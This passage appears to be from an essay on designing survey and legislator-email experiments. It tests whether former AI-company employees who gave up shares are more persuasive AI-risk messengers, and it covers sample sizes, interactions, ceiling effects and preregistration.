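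The interaction will equal the full effect of sacrifice only if giving something up helps the former employee and does nothing for the scientist. If the scientist gains 30% as much as the former employee, each group needs about four times as many people as in a simple comparison, according to calculations by Data Colada, a blog on research methods. For a sacrifice that adds 0.10 for the former employee, that would be 6,400 people per group, or 25,600 across the four groups.

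A researcher who kept groups of 1,568 would have only a 51% chance of detecting even an interaction as large as 0.10. A significant effect of sacrifice for the former employee and a nonsignificant one for the scientist would not show that the two effects differ. Data Colada lists inferring a difference from this pattern among the common reasons why interaction studies appear to succeed.

Small studies also exaggerate the interactions they find. In Gelman's example, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an average effect but only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. When the interaction reaches significance, the estimate is on average more than three times the true value. Without funding for tens of thousands of participants, the researchers should report the interaction with its margin of error and not expect a clear answer.

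Researchers can save money by measuring participants' concern about AI a week or so before showing them the warning. If the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier ones cuts the required sample by 0.7², or 49%. Detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations would then take about 800 people per group instead of 1,568. The delay also makes participants less likely to repeat their earlier answers just to seem consistent.

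Correcting for multiple comparisons would raise the required sample size again. Seven groups make 21 pairs, so the researchers should choose their main comparisons in advance. If they choose the three subtractions and divide the 5% significance threshold by three, detecting an effect of 0.10 between two groups requires about 2,094 people per group. The saving from the earlier survey reduces that to about 1,070 per group, or 7,500 in total.

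### People who have heard the story or are already worried

Coxon's resignation was national news, and even local outlets such as MPR News carried the Associated Press report (*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Many participants who read about a former researcher giving up shares will think of him. Their answers may then reflect everything else they know about the case, including his colleagues' support and his critics' replies. Participants he had already persuaded may not change their minds again, which would make the experiment underestimate the effect of hearing an insider for the first time.

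The earlier survey can partly address this by asking people whether they have heard of anyone leaving an AI company over safety, and if so, whom. The question has to come before the experiment because the descriptions could remind people of a resignation. The researchers can then compare the insider effect between people who knew of a resignation and people who did not. That comparison is another interaction, so it will be imprecise, and people who follow the news also differ in other ways. Making the invented speaker unlike Coxon also helps, which is one reason David Marsh is 41 and not 27.

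Many people are also already so worried that a warning would have little visible effect. In the Quinnipiac survey, 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival, so if the experiment just asked whether people were concerned, only about a quarter could move from no to yes.

This ceiling could distort the comparisons as well as shrink the differences. Suppose the former employee persuades almost everyone who can be persuaded without mentioning a sacrifice. Mentioning his lost shares could then add nothing, while a sacrifice could still help the scientist, who persuades fewer people to begin with. The results would suggest that sacrifice matters less for insiders even if people found it equally impressive in both speakers.

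It would help to use a question that leaves more room for answers to shift toward greater concern. When Quinnipiac asked what AI companies should do, 30% of respondents chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated and 47% chose to slow down, so a warning could move many people from slowing down to stopping. A scale from 0 to 100 for the chance of catastrophe would also leave room for change, although people use such scales inconsistently.

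Republicans have more room than Democrats to become worried about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans. If former employees had a larger effect on Republicans, this difference might be the only reason.

### Real speakers and legislators

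An invented speaker lets researchers change one fact at a time but may be less persuasive than a famous one. Brutger and colleagues tested this with 4,039 Americans who read that a politician had endorsed protection for immigrants brought to the country as children. Endorsements by Donald Trump or Joe Biden affected opinions more than endorsements by an invented politician called Stephen Smith, but endorsements by two little-known senators did not. The invented David Marsh is therefore a fair substitute for an unknown former employee but a poor one for Geoffrey Hinton.

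Telling people that a scenario was hypothetical made no detectable difference in any of the three experiments Brutger and colleagues ran. Researchers testing insider status against sacrifice could therefore tell participants that David Marsh is invented, rather than deceive them about a subject as frightening as extinction.

A companion experiment could use real people and vary which true facts about them are mentioned. One group would read Coxon's warning with the sentence about his shares and another without it. Hinton could be described as a Nobel laureate or as a former Google researcher. Dafoe and colleagues call this a selective-history design. It works badly when respondents already know the omitted facts, so it would suit a less famous former employee better than Coxon.

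Even a perfect survey experiment measures a warning's effect only on people who read it, and most of the public will never see it. *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?* (Barabas and Jerit, 2010) compared experiments on Medicare and immigration with real government announcements on the same subjects. Information changed attitudes in the experiments, but the announcements had a detectable effect only among people who had been exposed to them. If a former employee's warning has an effect of 0.10 on those who read it and reaches a tenth of the public, the average effect on the public is 0.01. A slightly less persuasive messenger could easily make up the difference by attracting more attention.

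Legislators need a separate test because they have staff to check claims and must answer to voters and lobbyists. That test could follow *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, a preregistered experiment that emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy in partnership with a think tank. The emails contained a story, expert information or background on the organisation. The researchers' summary for LSE, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), concludes that stories engaged legislators as well as expertise did, and that arguments about ethical harm worked as well as those about economic competitiveness in both parties.

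An email experiment on messengers could replace the story and the expert information with different speakers, but the number of state legislators would limit its sample size. Dividing 7,300 offices among seven groups leaves about 1,040 in each, enough to detect a difference of 0.12. Using only the two scientists and the two former employees would leave 1,825 in each, and the smallest detectable difference would be 0.09 for a simple comparison and 0.13 for the interaction. The speakers would have to be real, since an office might invite one to testify. Opens and replies would measure interest in the email, but not whether a legislator would vote for a bill.

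### Follow-up and preregistration

A campaign also needs to know whether any advantage lasts until people vote or contact a representative. The researchers could question everyone again after four weeks, without repeating the warning. They could remind a random half of each group who the speaker was, since reminders preserved a source's influence in earlier research.

The follow-up will be less precise than the main survey. If 70% of participants return and an insider effect of 0.10 has shrunk by a third, a follow-up of groups that started with 1,568 people each would have only about a 35% chance of detecting it. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would improve precision here too. The researchers should report any difference in dropout between groups.

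The researchers should preregister the texts, the main comparisons, the sample size and the rules for excluding people. They should exclude people for inattention using only questions asked before the warning. Removing those who later forget the speaker's job could remove different kinds of people from each group, since a $2 million sacrifice is easier to remember than an interview in March. The researchers should also name in advance any subgroups they plan to compare, because Gelman warns that when the main effect is disappointing, researchers can usually find an interaction that looks significant if they try enough of them.

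The plan should also specify what would count as a negligible effect. With 1,568 people per group, the margin of error on a simple comparison is about 0.07 standard deviations either way. If the estimated insider effect were zero, an advantage above 0.07 would be unlikely, and a campaign could reasonably choose its spokesperson for other reasons, such as availability or speaking well on television.
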